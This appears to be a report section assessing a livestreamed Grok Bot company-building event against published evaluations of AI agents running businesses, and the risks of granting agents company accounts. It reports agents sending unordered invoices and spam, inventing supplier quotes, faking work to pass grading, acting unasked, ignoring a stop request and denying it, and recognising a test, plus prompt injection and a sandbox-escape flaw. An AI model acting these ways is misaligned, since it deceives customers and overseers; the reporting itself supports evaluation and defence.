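*Atria Dawn* (2026) shows that two reasonable measures of how much agents did can give very different results. In the study, people who had used agents recalled the most consequential difficulty in each task. Of 588 such difficulties, people got the work moving again in 76% and the agents recovered by themselves in 23%. People mostly helped by supplying missing context, clarifying what they wanted, diagnosing the problem or suggesting another method. They took over the job in only 0.7% of cases and edited part of the work themselves in 3.2%. The agents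 therefore produced nearly all the output, even though people resolved most of the difficulties. A livestream could support a claim about either measure if the team recorded all the help it gave, including any off camera.

To show that Grok is better or cheaper, SpaceXAI would need a comparison, such as a similar team doing the same job with a rival product or without agents, and the full cost of both attempts. The announced event had only one team, so even a successful build could not have shown either.

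A viable business has customers who keep paying more than it costs to serve them. Three days is long enough for a first sale, but if the product were a monthly subscription, even a customer who signed up on the first morning would not be due to renew until mid-October. Even if the company thrived, that would not show how much of its success was due to Grok.

### The case for building in public

A company can film fifty attempts at a two-minute promotional clip and show the best one, but it has much less room to do that in a continuous broadcast of 28½ hours. Viewers can see how long a Bot takes, how often someone rewords a request, and which jobs the presenters abandon.

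Anthropic's *Claude Plays Pokémon* is a good precedent. In February 2025 the company began streaming its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it played a children's video game. The agent could navigate menus and win battles, but it also spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of the game, when most children can finish the whole game in about 25, as Kapoor and colleagues note in their survey of such projects. An edited video would have shown the successes and left out the long failure, which was probably the most informative part of the broadcast.

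Researchers also have scientific reasons to test agents on one large, messy job. They usually rely on benchmarks, large sets of tasks that a computer can grade. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate an agent's ability, because developers can train for any task specified precisely enough to grade. Benchmarks can also understate it, because an agent may fail on a login page that has nothing to do with the skill under test. The researchers therefore recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a long task in the real world, people may help it past incidental obstacles, and experts study how it behaved.

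Researchers asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of those were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash. Only one was the agent's fault, when it lost track of login details it already had. Although this was a single trial without a comparison team, it showed that an agent could get through nearly all of the paperwork a real company required. Building a company involves much more of the same work, such as opening accounts, completing forms and waiting for outsiders.

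The recordings also let viewers go back and count the corrections. But a video of the presenters is much less complete than a log of what the Bots did. In the app test, the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. The researchers missed this at the time and found it later in the agent's logs. A viewer of the livestream would have been even more likely to miss something similar, because several Bots can work at once on separate screens.

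### Objections

SpaceXAI chose both the task and the people. It could have picked a product that agents build well, and because it didn't name the product beforehand, the presenters could have switched to an easier one after a bad start. Some evidence suggests that the choice of task matters a great deal. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has run agents repeatedly on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of these sets of runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

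This partly answers another common objection, that the livestream was only one trial. If business tasks behave like METR's, which are mostly about software, a second attempt at the same product would probably have ended the same way. But this makes the choice of task a more serious problem, because the choice of product would then largely determine the result.

Independent researchers also have to worry about their own influence on the results. Some of the people behind the App Store test later wrote, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress. They want future teams to include "adversarial collaborators" who don't share it. SpaceXAI could have done something similar by letting a critic choose the product.

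The presenters were also expert users, as Tan's reported output suggests. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tested agents in professional software, found that human help can make a large difference. On one set of tasks in a code editor, a weaker model succeeded 6.7% of the time alone and 66.7% of the time when a person could take over. It also needed about 12 steps on average instead of 45. The gains were limited when people waited for the agent to ask for help, because it seldom did. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the user notices trouble, and SpaceXAI's staff should be unusually good at that with their own product. Their success would show what skilled users can do with Grok Bot, but a shop owner trying it for the first time would probably achieve less.

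A single trial still can't give a precise estimate of how often Grok Bot would succeed. At the usual 95% level of confidence, its true success rate could be as low as 5% after one success in one attempt, or as high as 95% after one failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, highly variable performance is a fault even when the average is acceptable. A business owner may also consider it a fault in an agent that sends invoices.

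The lack of a comparison team matters more because building a product in three days was possible before agents. Small teams have done it for years at hackathons, events where they write software over a few days, though most aim only for a prototype they can show at the end. To judge how much Grok Bot helped, we would need to know how far Palmer, Tan and Sadanani would have got without it, and they may well be fast programmers.

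Hackathons also show how much of a quick build can predate the event. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021) traced the code in 22,183 projects and found that teams had created only about 9% of the files during the event. This is mostly legitimate, since programmers routinely reuse existing code. Preparation with Grok Bot is harder to see because Bots keep memories and saved skills from earlier jobs. The presenters could honestly start the product from scratch while their Bots already stored the presenters' preferences for planning, writing code and publishing a website. Preparation is fine if the team discloses it. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, did two practice runs before their App Store test and reported about eight hours of setup.

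The livestream can't answer the last objection, that three days is too short to show whether customers stay. It's also too short to show whether the founders stay. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes results from a study that followed five teams of Microsoft employees after a 2017 company hackathon. Just after the event, 70% of participants wanted to continue. More than three months later, two of the five projects were set to go on, but without any of their original team members. The planning guide *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) likewise warns that interest can fade quickly and that prizes help only briefly. SpaceXAI's presenters had jobs to return to, so their company could close for reasons unrelated to the quality of the Bots' work.

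### Why people's help has to be counted

A simple calculation shows how much a little help can change the result. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any test of Grok Bot. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent has a 95% chance of completing each one, and a single failure ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing unaided is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

Now suppose that people watch the agent, and catch and repair 80% of its failures. The agent still fails at 5% of steps, but only a fifth of those failures remain, so the chance of getting past each step rises to 99%. The chance of finishing becomes

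0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

The rate of finished jobs has more than doubled, even though the agent is no better than before. The effect grows with the length of the job. Doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains this for a closely related model.

| Steps in the job | Finished unaided | Finished when people repair 80% of failures |
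|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% |

In this example, people make fewer than one repair per 20-step job on average. Yet about 56% of the finished jobs would have failed without a repair. A viewer who sees only the finished work can't tell these jobs from the ones the agent completed alone.

This is close to what happens in practice at one large AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at its researchers' agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful ones. The similarity to 56% is a coincidence, but the finding makes it more credible that a successful long job often includes human help.

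The assumption of independence leaves out effects that can make success more or less likely. Agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, which raises the chance of finishing. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from a similar formula, then finds that real models' accuracy changes during a long task and that they may correct themselves. Errors can also spread. If a Bot misunderstands who the customer is at step two, it may carry out the next eighteen steps perfectly and still produce something nobody wants.

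Jobs also differ in difficulty. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time in half of all jobs and 91% in the other half, its average is still 95%. But it finishes about 48% of 20-step jobs instead of 36%, because its failures are concentrated in the hard ones.

Researchers disagree about what this means for real agents. Ord had assumed a constant failure rate, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that newer analysis had persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. Zhao replies that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Researchers need repeated runs and some further assumptions to tell the two explanations apart, and the livestream offers only one run.

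The repairs aren't independent either. Someone who overlooks a kind of mistake once will probably overlook it again, so the 80% may be far too high for work outside the presenters' expertise. Three software people would probably catch most coding errors, but might miss a bad clause in a contract every time.

### A more informative version

SpaceXAI could keep the livestream and learn much more from it by adding four things.

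1. Fix the task in advance. SpaceXAI should publish which claim it is testing and what will count as success, and let someone outside the company choose the product from a list shortly before the start. Publishing the product isn't enough for success. Apple approved the breathing app even though its sound switch did nothing. The presenters should also disclose any code, skills and memories that they bring with them. Asking observers for predictions beforehand would help too. When Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did this, nine of eleven respondents expected the agents to get trapped in errors they couldn't resolve. In fact the agents handled nearly all the engineering themselves.

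2. Log every intervention and every cost. For each intervention, the team should record when it happened, why, how long the recovery took, and whether the Bot then resumed the job. It should separate advice from takeovers, and obstacles such as a CAPTCHA from the Bot's own mistakes. *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents in simulated conversations with users, gives an explicit correction more weight than a gentle nudge. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) also recommends counting the times an agent stalls or goes in circles without noticing. SpaceXAI would have to add the name of the model behind each step, which users can't see. Costs should include staff time, preparation and model use at the normal price. The App Store test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

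3. Add a comparison team. It should have similar skills and the same brief, hours and budget, but use a rival product or no agents. Several pairs of teams would be better than one. A cheaper option is to adapt the method that Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question of a research paper that was still unpublished, then asked its authors to grade the result. For a company, the organisers could find founders with an unreleased product, give the Grok Bot team the same starting problem, and have the founders judge what it builds. The founders might favour their own approach, so possible customers should also compare the two products without knowing who made them.

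4. Check the business months later. SpaceXAI should set the dates before the event and report the result even if the company has closed. The check should cover how many customers with no connection to SpaceX are still paying, whether their payments cover the costs, and how many hours people spend running the company. Someone should also agree in advance to run it after the presenters go back to their jobs. If the September build did produce a company, SpaceXAI could still do a six-month check, which would fall on 17 March 2027.

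## How do AI agents perform when their business work is measured?

Several groups have given AI agents a business to run or a paid job to finish and published the results. None of these tests seems to have used Grok Bot, though some used Grok models. In most of them, the agents had less help than Palmer, Tan and Sadanani could give their Bots. The results therefore show more about what agents can do alone than about what skilled users can do with them.

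### Project Vend, a shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, tests AI systems for safety and has since run many of the experiments with real businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first phase, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents decided what to stock, when to reorder, how much to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers could send them requests on Slack. People did physical jobs such as restocking and, when an agent asked, sometimes helped with orders for a fee.

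The first shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Anthropic later said that mischievous employees had goaded Claudius into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, well below cost. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. They gave it a customer database, a view of its stock and web search. They added two more agents, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius, and expanded to three locations. AllMind's *Project Vend*, which appears to be an automated summary, reports better sourcing and pricing and some profitable merchandise. It also mentions a day with $408.75 in revenue and a point when the business had reached $2,649.20 of a $15,000 quarterly target, but neither figure is a profit.

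A similar kiosk in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal did much worse. According to Futurism, one agent ran the kiosk and a second acted as its chief executive, with $1,000 to start. They ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and ran out of money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that reporters had manipulated the kiosk's agent into giving away its entire stock. Ordinary customers would try less hard to manipulate an agent, but a business open to the public can't choose who talks to it. The chief executive agent did not prevent the collapse, which is a warning for Grok Bot users who put a chief of staff in charge of their other Bots.

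Andon Labs has since said that the best models could run its vending machines at a profit by the end of 2025, according to a Japanese summary in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). This is the company's own account, and it is unclear whether it counted the cost of running the models when calculating the profit.

### A shop and a café with rent to pay

An office vending machine has an easy market, because the same people walk past it every day and it needs little space. In April 2026 Andon Labs tried two businesses without those advantages: a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

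The owners gave Luna, the shop's agent, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

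Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers. People still do the physical work and bear some of the legal responsibility. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. The café's lead agent found a barista by posting the job, screening résumés, interviewing by phone and making offers.

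The founders' doubts about Luna's forecast were justified. In September, Slashdot relayed an SFGate reporter's account of visiting the shop, under a headline that said it had no customers and was losing money fast. The technews summary from the same week confirms that both businesses were still losing money, with high rent and staff costs. Andon Labs expects them to become profitable because it has seen clear improvement with each better model. So far, its agents have made money only where the customers were already in the building.

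### Evan Ratliff's start-up

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something closer to a software company when he founded HurumoAI, a start-up staffed with agents, for the second season of his podcast *Shell Game*. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Ratliff was chief executive alongside an agent called Kyle. Other agents held jobs such as head of sales and marketing.

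According to Scientific American's introduction to an interview with Ratliff, the agents built an app and became very good at writing LinkedIn posts. They also began talking to one another without his knowledge. There seems to be no published profit figure.

Ratliff had human help running the company. Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2025) credits a technical adviser, Maty Bohacek. According to StationLM's *Shell Game* (2025), a machine-made summary of the first episode, the agents had no lasting memory between conversations and could not carry out complex tasks without a lot of human engineering, which suggests why he was needed.

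Grok Bot has the kind of memory that Ratliff's agents lacked, so some of his difficulties in 2025 may no longer apply. His project was also journalism and did not include a controlled comparison of models. It mainly shows how easily a company can look busy, since agents can produce an app and regular posts whether or not anyone wants to buy.

### Seven agents told to make money

On 5 September 2026, ten days before Grok Bot Galaxy, the research group Bottleneck Labs published *7 AI models ran real businesses*, a report on a test that also lasted three days and included a Grok model. Each of the seven agents received an unlocked Mac mini, an email address, a way to take card payments and a bank account holding $300, and was told to make as much money as it could. No one helped the agents, but people halted two of the runs after complaints.

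No agent earned anything from a customer. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together the agents spent about $360 of their starting money, plus around $2,800 on running the models.

Grok 4.5 chose résumé rewriting as the fastest way to make money and set up a service called ApplyBoost. It collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from the forum Hacker News and wrote to them repeatedly. Several told it to stop, and one started a public thread to complain about receiving roughly three messages a day. When Grok reached its email limit, it sent people invoices for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would deliver those by email. Its invoices came to $81. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 also sent invoices for work people had not ordered, 50 in all, totalling $12,350. Bottleneck Labs voided them all.

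Other agents caused less harm but did no more business. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages and got no reply to its first 20 messages. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its 72 hours, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

The agents set up their services with little trouble but lacked demand. They sent 2,797 emails, but people saw the advertisements they bought only 76 times, and only 11 real visitors came to their sites. A $300 budget would limit any founder, and the open-ended instruction gave the agents no rules about whom they could contact. Even so, the result is bad for Grok 4.5, which sent hundreds of messages and found no buyer. The test did not include Grok 4.6, which the presenters' Bots probably used.

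### Fifteen businesses with better rules

Andon Labs ran a stricter version, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, at the end of November. Three models each thought up and launched five businesses, which ran for 77 hours with real money and real customers. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could create further agents to help. The agents could not contact strangers uninvited, and they had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

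All fifteen lost money.

| Model | Sales from five businesses | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent so little. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Fable earned most of its revenue from two businesses. One sold energy-code reports to builders, and the other sold printed funeral programmes. The funeral business also lost the most of the fifteen, $503, despite making two sales.

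The agents were supposed to work without human help, but the division between their work and human work was not entirely clear. Faisal reports that Astra filed 21 requests for help and would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini completed tasks that the other two models passed to a person.

Andon Labs concluded that the best models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. A rough calculation shows how close Fable came. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases. The typical rate for businesses run by people is about 4%. At that rate, the same clicks would have brought in

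$698 × 4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ $1,642,

and the loss would have fallen to about $70 across all five businesses. This assumes that the extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil. It also treats the gap between 1.7% and 4% as small, when closing it is a large part of what marketing staff do.

Five businesses per model is a small sample, and the weeks before Christmas are an unusual time to sell things. Andon Labs also did not test a Grok model. But no other test is as close to what SpaceXAI announced, since the agents had to go from an idea to paying customers in about three days. The main difference is that the agents worked without people like Palmer, Tan or Sadanani to improve the idea or rewrite a failing advertisement.

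### A simulated year with a vending machine

Testing agents on real businesses is slow and expensive, and the customers differ each time. A simulation lets researchers run every model through similar conditions several times. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the best-known one. In its first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders, or got into "meltdown" loops from which they seldom recovered. These failures did not cluster around when a model's working memory filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the cause.

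*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, gives an agent $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, which costs it $2 a day. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but it ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent gets no human help, and its score is its bank balance at the end.

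Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from 24 September, a week after Grok Bot Galaxy. The last column below compares them with about $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, which appears in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

| Model | Average balance after one year | Share of the human estimate |
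|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 | 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | under 1% |

Grok has improved very quickly on this benchmark. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money, Grok 4.6 was fifth on the leaderboard before the new models arrived, and Grok 4.7 was the first Grok model to beat the newest Claude Opus. If the presenters' Bots ran on Grok 4.6, their model could keep a simple business going for a simulated year and multiply its money many times.

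The human figure of $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy would earn, and nobody seems to have earned that much in the simulation. It is also much higher than the human baseline in the first version, which Claude Opus 4 passed in May 2025. The scores exclude the cost of the model, which was $810 a run for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. They also don't penalise dishonesty. Grok 4.7 invented rival quotes to get lower prices and refused most refunds, which can raise a balance in a simulation but would lose a real shop some of its customers and suppliers.

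A strong model can also do badly because it recognises the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that in November Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, assumed a supplier's closure was staged and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the designers had included such problems. But it also missed the wholesale discounts by placing only small orders.

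Two weeks later the same model made 11 of the 12 sales in Andon Labs' real businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose predecessor led the simulation, made none. One likely reason is that customers in Vending-Bench come to the machine without any persuasion, and sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can buy, stock and price goods over a long period, but almost no evidence of whether it can find a buyer.

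### Single pieces of paid work

Other researchers test agents on jobs that a business would pay for, rather than on running the business itself. TheAgentCompany (2024), an early example, tested agents in a simulated software company. The best agent, using a model that is now two years old, completed about a quarter of the tasks.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance commissions. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The fields include architecture, animation, graphic design, audio, data analysis and web apps. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work, which human evaluators compare with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

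When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how far newer models have gone:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best rate rose sixfold in less than a year and has probably risen further, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Part of the gain comes from a better set-up, which gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, about 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. No person corrected the work along the way. Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six. Grok 4's 2.1% rate doesn't indicate how well Grok Bot performs, because Grok Bot uses models several versions newer.

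Human grading was essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the crude 3D model underneath. One Grok Bot can review another's work, and the reviewing Bot may miss the same things.

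AI models score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the tasks. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%. Most GDPval tasks involve making a document, spreadsheet or presentation from supplied material, which suits language models better than animation or 3D design.

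More recent scores often come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. Grok 4.6 scored 1,753 on it, according to Keenable's *Fable 5.1 leads the only clean cross-model index*. The score is an Elo rating, as in chess, so it shows how a model does against other models, not the percentage of tasks it completes to an expert's standard.

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and GDPval in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks rise. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that an agent could do a whole job. At a company, someone first has to notice that a task needs doing, find the right files and work out what the client meant.

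Two later tests support their caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *DAYJOB*, a tax-work benchmark made by the company Surge AI, agents must search a client's records for problems the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it satisfies 95% of the grading criteria. This is strict, but a tax return with one serious error is not much use to a founder. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts, and Grok 4.7 passed 5%.

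### Why long programming tasks are a poor guide to selling

Results for software are far better. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. An agent may finish these tasks much faster than a person. METR used new tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software.

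The 27-hour figure doesn't show that an agent can do that much sales or customer support work. A checkable answer helps the agent as well as the tester. When code fails, the agent can read the error message, change something and run it again, a hundred times if necessary. A customer who loses interest usually stops replying, so the agent doesn't learn whether the cause was the price, the product or the third reminder.

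A task's length is also a bad measure of its difficulty outside programming. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index and found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents could finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or play-test a game, which a professional can do quickly. A 20-minute sales call is therefore not necessarily easy for an agent.

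Failures also do more harm in business work than in programming. A programming team can discard a bad attempt and keep the good one, so an agent that succeeds half the time may still be very useful. In customer support, an agent's wrong answer reaches the customer before anyone can discard it.

### How well the evidence covers each stage of a business

The table matches these tests to the stages of a business, some of which have much more evidence than others. The last column shows how much evidence there is for each stage, not how well the agents did.

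| Stage | Closest evidence | Main result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | METR's tasks | Half of tasks completed at up to 27 skilled-human hours | Strong |
| Design and other finished pieces of work | Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety) | 15.8% up to a professional's standard, with Claude Fable 5 | Good for single jobs |
| Buying, stocking and pricing | Vending-Bench 2 (Andon Labs) and office vending machines | Steady profits, but at most a quarter of the human estimate | Fair |
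| Tax | Surge AI | 10.8% of attempts passed, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Thin |
| Hiring and managing staff | Andon Labs' shop and café | Agents hired people, and one made mistakes with schedules | Two cases |
| Winning customers | Bottleneck Labs and Faisal | 12 sales by 22 businesses | Weak |
| Supporting customers | Refund requests in Vending-Bench 2 | Grok 4.7 refused most of them | Very weak |
| Keeping customers | No direct test | None | Almost none |

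Coding comes first because it is easy to test. Researchers can run the same task many times and have a computer check the result. With sales, they can't send a second agent to the same customers to see whether it would sell more. Most of what they know about winning customers comes from 22 small businesses that each ran for about three days. Those tests produced a clear result because sales are easy to count, but there were so few sales that one large order would have changed the ranking.

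Better benchmarks may not cover sales and customer support soon. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should focus on the fields where the best models will have the most effect. Their new benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including software engineering, finance, law and chip design, but none in sales or customer support.

Nine of the 14 hours of guest sessions in SpaceXAI's programme for Grok Bot Galaxy were about sales, marketing, support or after-sales care, the stages with the least independent evidence. The presenters' own build was probably better supported by evidence for as long as it consisted of writing software.

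Evidence on whether AI agents can keep customers will take the longest to collect, because a business has to stay open long enough for people to have a reason to come back. Andon Market has a three-year lease, so if it survives, it could be among the first businesses to show whether an agent's customers return.

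## What are the risks of giving agents a company's accounts?

An agent can do a company's work only if it can use the company's accounts, so each new job for a Bot also adds a way for it to do damage. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five Bots on SpaceXAI's accounting team that check contracts, open and close customer accounts, generate invoices, answer billing questions and collect payment. To do this, they presumably need access to the contracts, the customer database, the billing system and an inbox. At a software start-up, Bots would also need access to the code.

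Grok Bot's access to money also grew soon after the livestream. On 26 September, Musk promoted a new feature that links the bot to a user's bank, card and investment accounts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026).

| What the Bot can use | Harm if it makes a mistake | Harm if someone deceives it | Harm if data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
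| Logins | It changes a setting and locks staff out | An outsider gets things done in an employee's name | Strangers can enter the account |
| Inbox | It promises a customer the wrong price | It forwards private messages | Customers' and lawyers' letters become public |
| Customer records | It overwrites or deletes them | It hands over the customer list | Customers become targets for fraud |
| Code | It releases a fault to every user | It adds a security hole to the product | Outsiders get the source code and any passwords in it |
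| Payment | It pays the same bill twice | It pays a false invoice | Balances and spending become visible |

The inbox is probably the most dangerous of these accounts to lose control of. Many services let people reset a password by email, so someone who controls a company's inbox can often get into its other accounts.

Agents can leak private data without an attacker. In *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, Ancell (2026) reported in October that chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending had appeared in his company's Slack after his agents shared one cloud computer. On a shared computer, a Bot that writes to colleagues can access what a finance Bot has downloaded.

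### When a Bot does more than its user asked

No instruction lists everything an agent should leave alone. A user who tells a Bot to "deal with" overdue invoices probably wants polite reminders, but the same words could also mean closing the customers' accounts. If the Bot misreads the instruction, the only firm limit is what its logins allow. In Bottleneck Labs' test, Grok 4.5 made this kind of mistake when it invoiced for work nobody had ordered.

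A Bot can also act without being asked. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports that in November, Ido Hoorvitch of the security company NewCore found Grok Bot starting work by itself in the background and using the apps its user had connected, under that user's identity. This activity left no trace in the chat. The Bot continued after being told to stop, and when asked, it denied having done anything.

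Ubergizmo's headline calls these "unapproved actions", which makes them sound worse than they were. The Bot still asked before it changed anything in an app. The problem was that it could read company data without a request. It may have falsely denied its background check-ins because the model had no record of them. Even so, users can't rely on a Bot to tell them what it has done.

NewCore reported this to Grok Bot's support staff on 4 November. Eight days later, a switch appeared that lets a team's administrator turn off the check-ins, which are on by default. It is unclear whether the version that Palmer, Tan and Sadanani used in September behaved the same way.

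### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides a command in text that an agent is going to read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The agent then follows the command as if its user had typed it. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* traces the problem to the models, which can't reliably tell a stranger's words from their user's. Developers have therefore had to add guardrails that look for suspicious commands and block them, which the article describes as limiting the danger without removing its cause.

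The danger depends on what else the agent can do. A Bot that only summarises public web pages has little private information to leak. A customer-support Bot reads messages from strangers, has access to customers' records and can send replies, so a successful injection could make it send one customer's details to another. Dividing the work between several Bots wouldn't help much, because they share a computer. Cursor advises giving a sensitive job its own user account, and so its own computer.

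SpaceXAI's defences include labelling outside text as untrusted before the model receives it and using a second model to compare the Bot's planned actions with what the user asked for. *Grok Bot security* says the company's measures "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk.

According to קאהאן (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, the Israeli security firm Profero found a more serious weakness that could let an attacker use a single malicious command to get out of the Bot's isolated workspace and into the email and other services connected to it. Profero reported the flaw to the company on 24 August and found it still unfixed more than 75 days later. If that is right, the presenters' Bots had the flaw throughout the livestream.

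### Data sent to the provider: the Grok Build case

To work on a document, a Bot has to send the contents to a model running on someone else's computers. Customers accept this when they sign up. The risk is that the provider collects more data than the job needs, or keeps the data longer than customers expect.

This happened in July 2026 with Grok Build, a different SpaceXAI product from Grok Bot. Grok Build was a coding tool that programmers ran on their own machines, not on a cloud computer. (In December, SpaceX gave the Grok Build name to what had been Cursor, which makes the two even easier to confuse.)

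In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the independent researcher cereblab (2026) recorded everything the tool sent out and found that it uploaded a programmer's whole repository, the folder that holds a project's code and the history of every change. In one test, the repository held 12 gigabytes of random files that the model never opened. Before the researcher stopped recording, the tool had sent 192 kilobytes to the model and more than 5 gigabytes, about 27,800 times as much, to xAI's storage.

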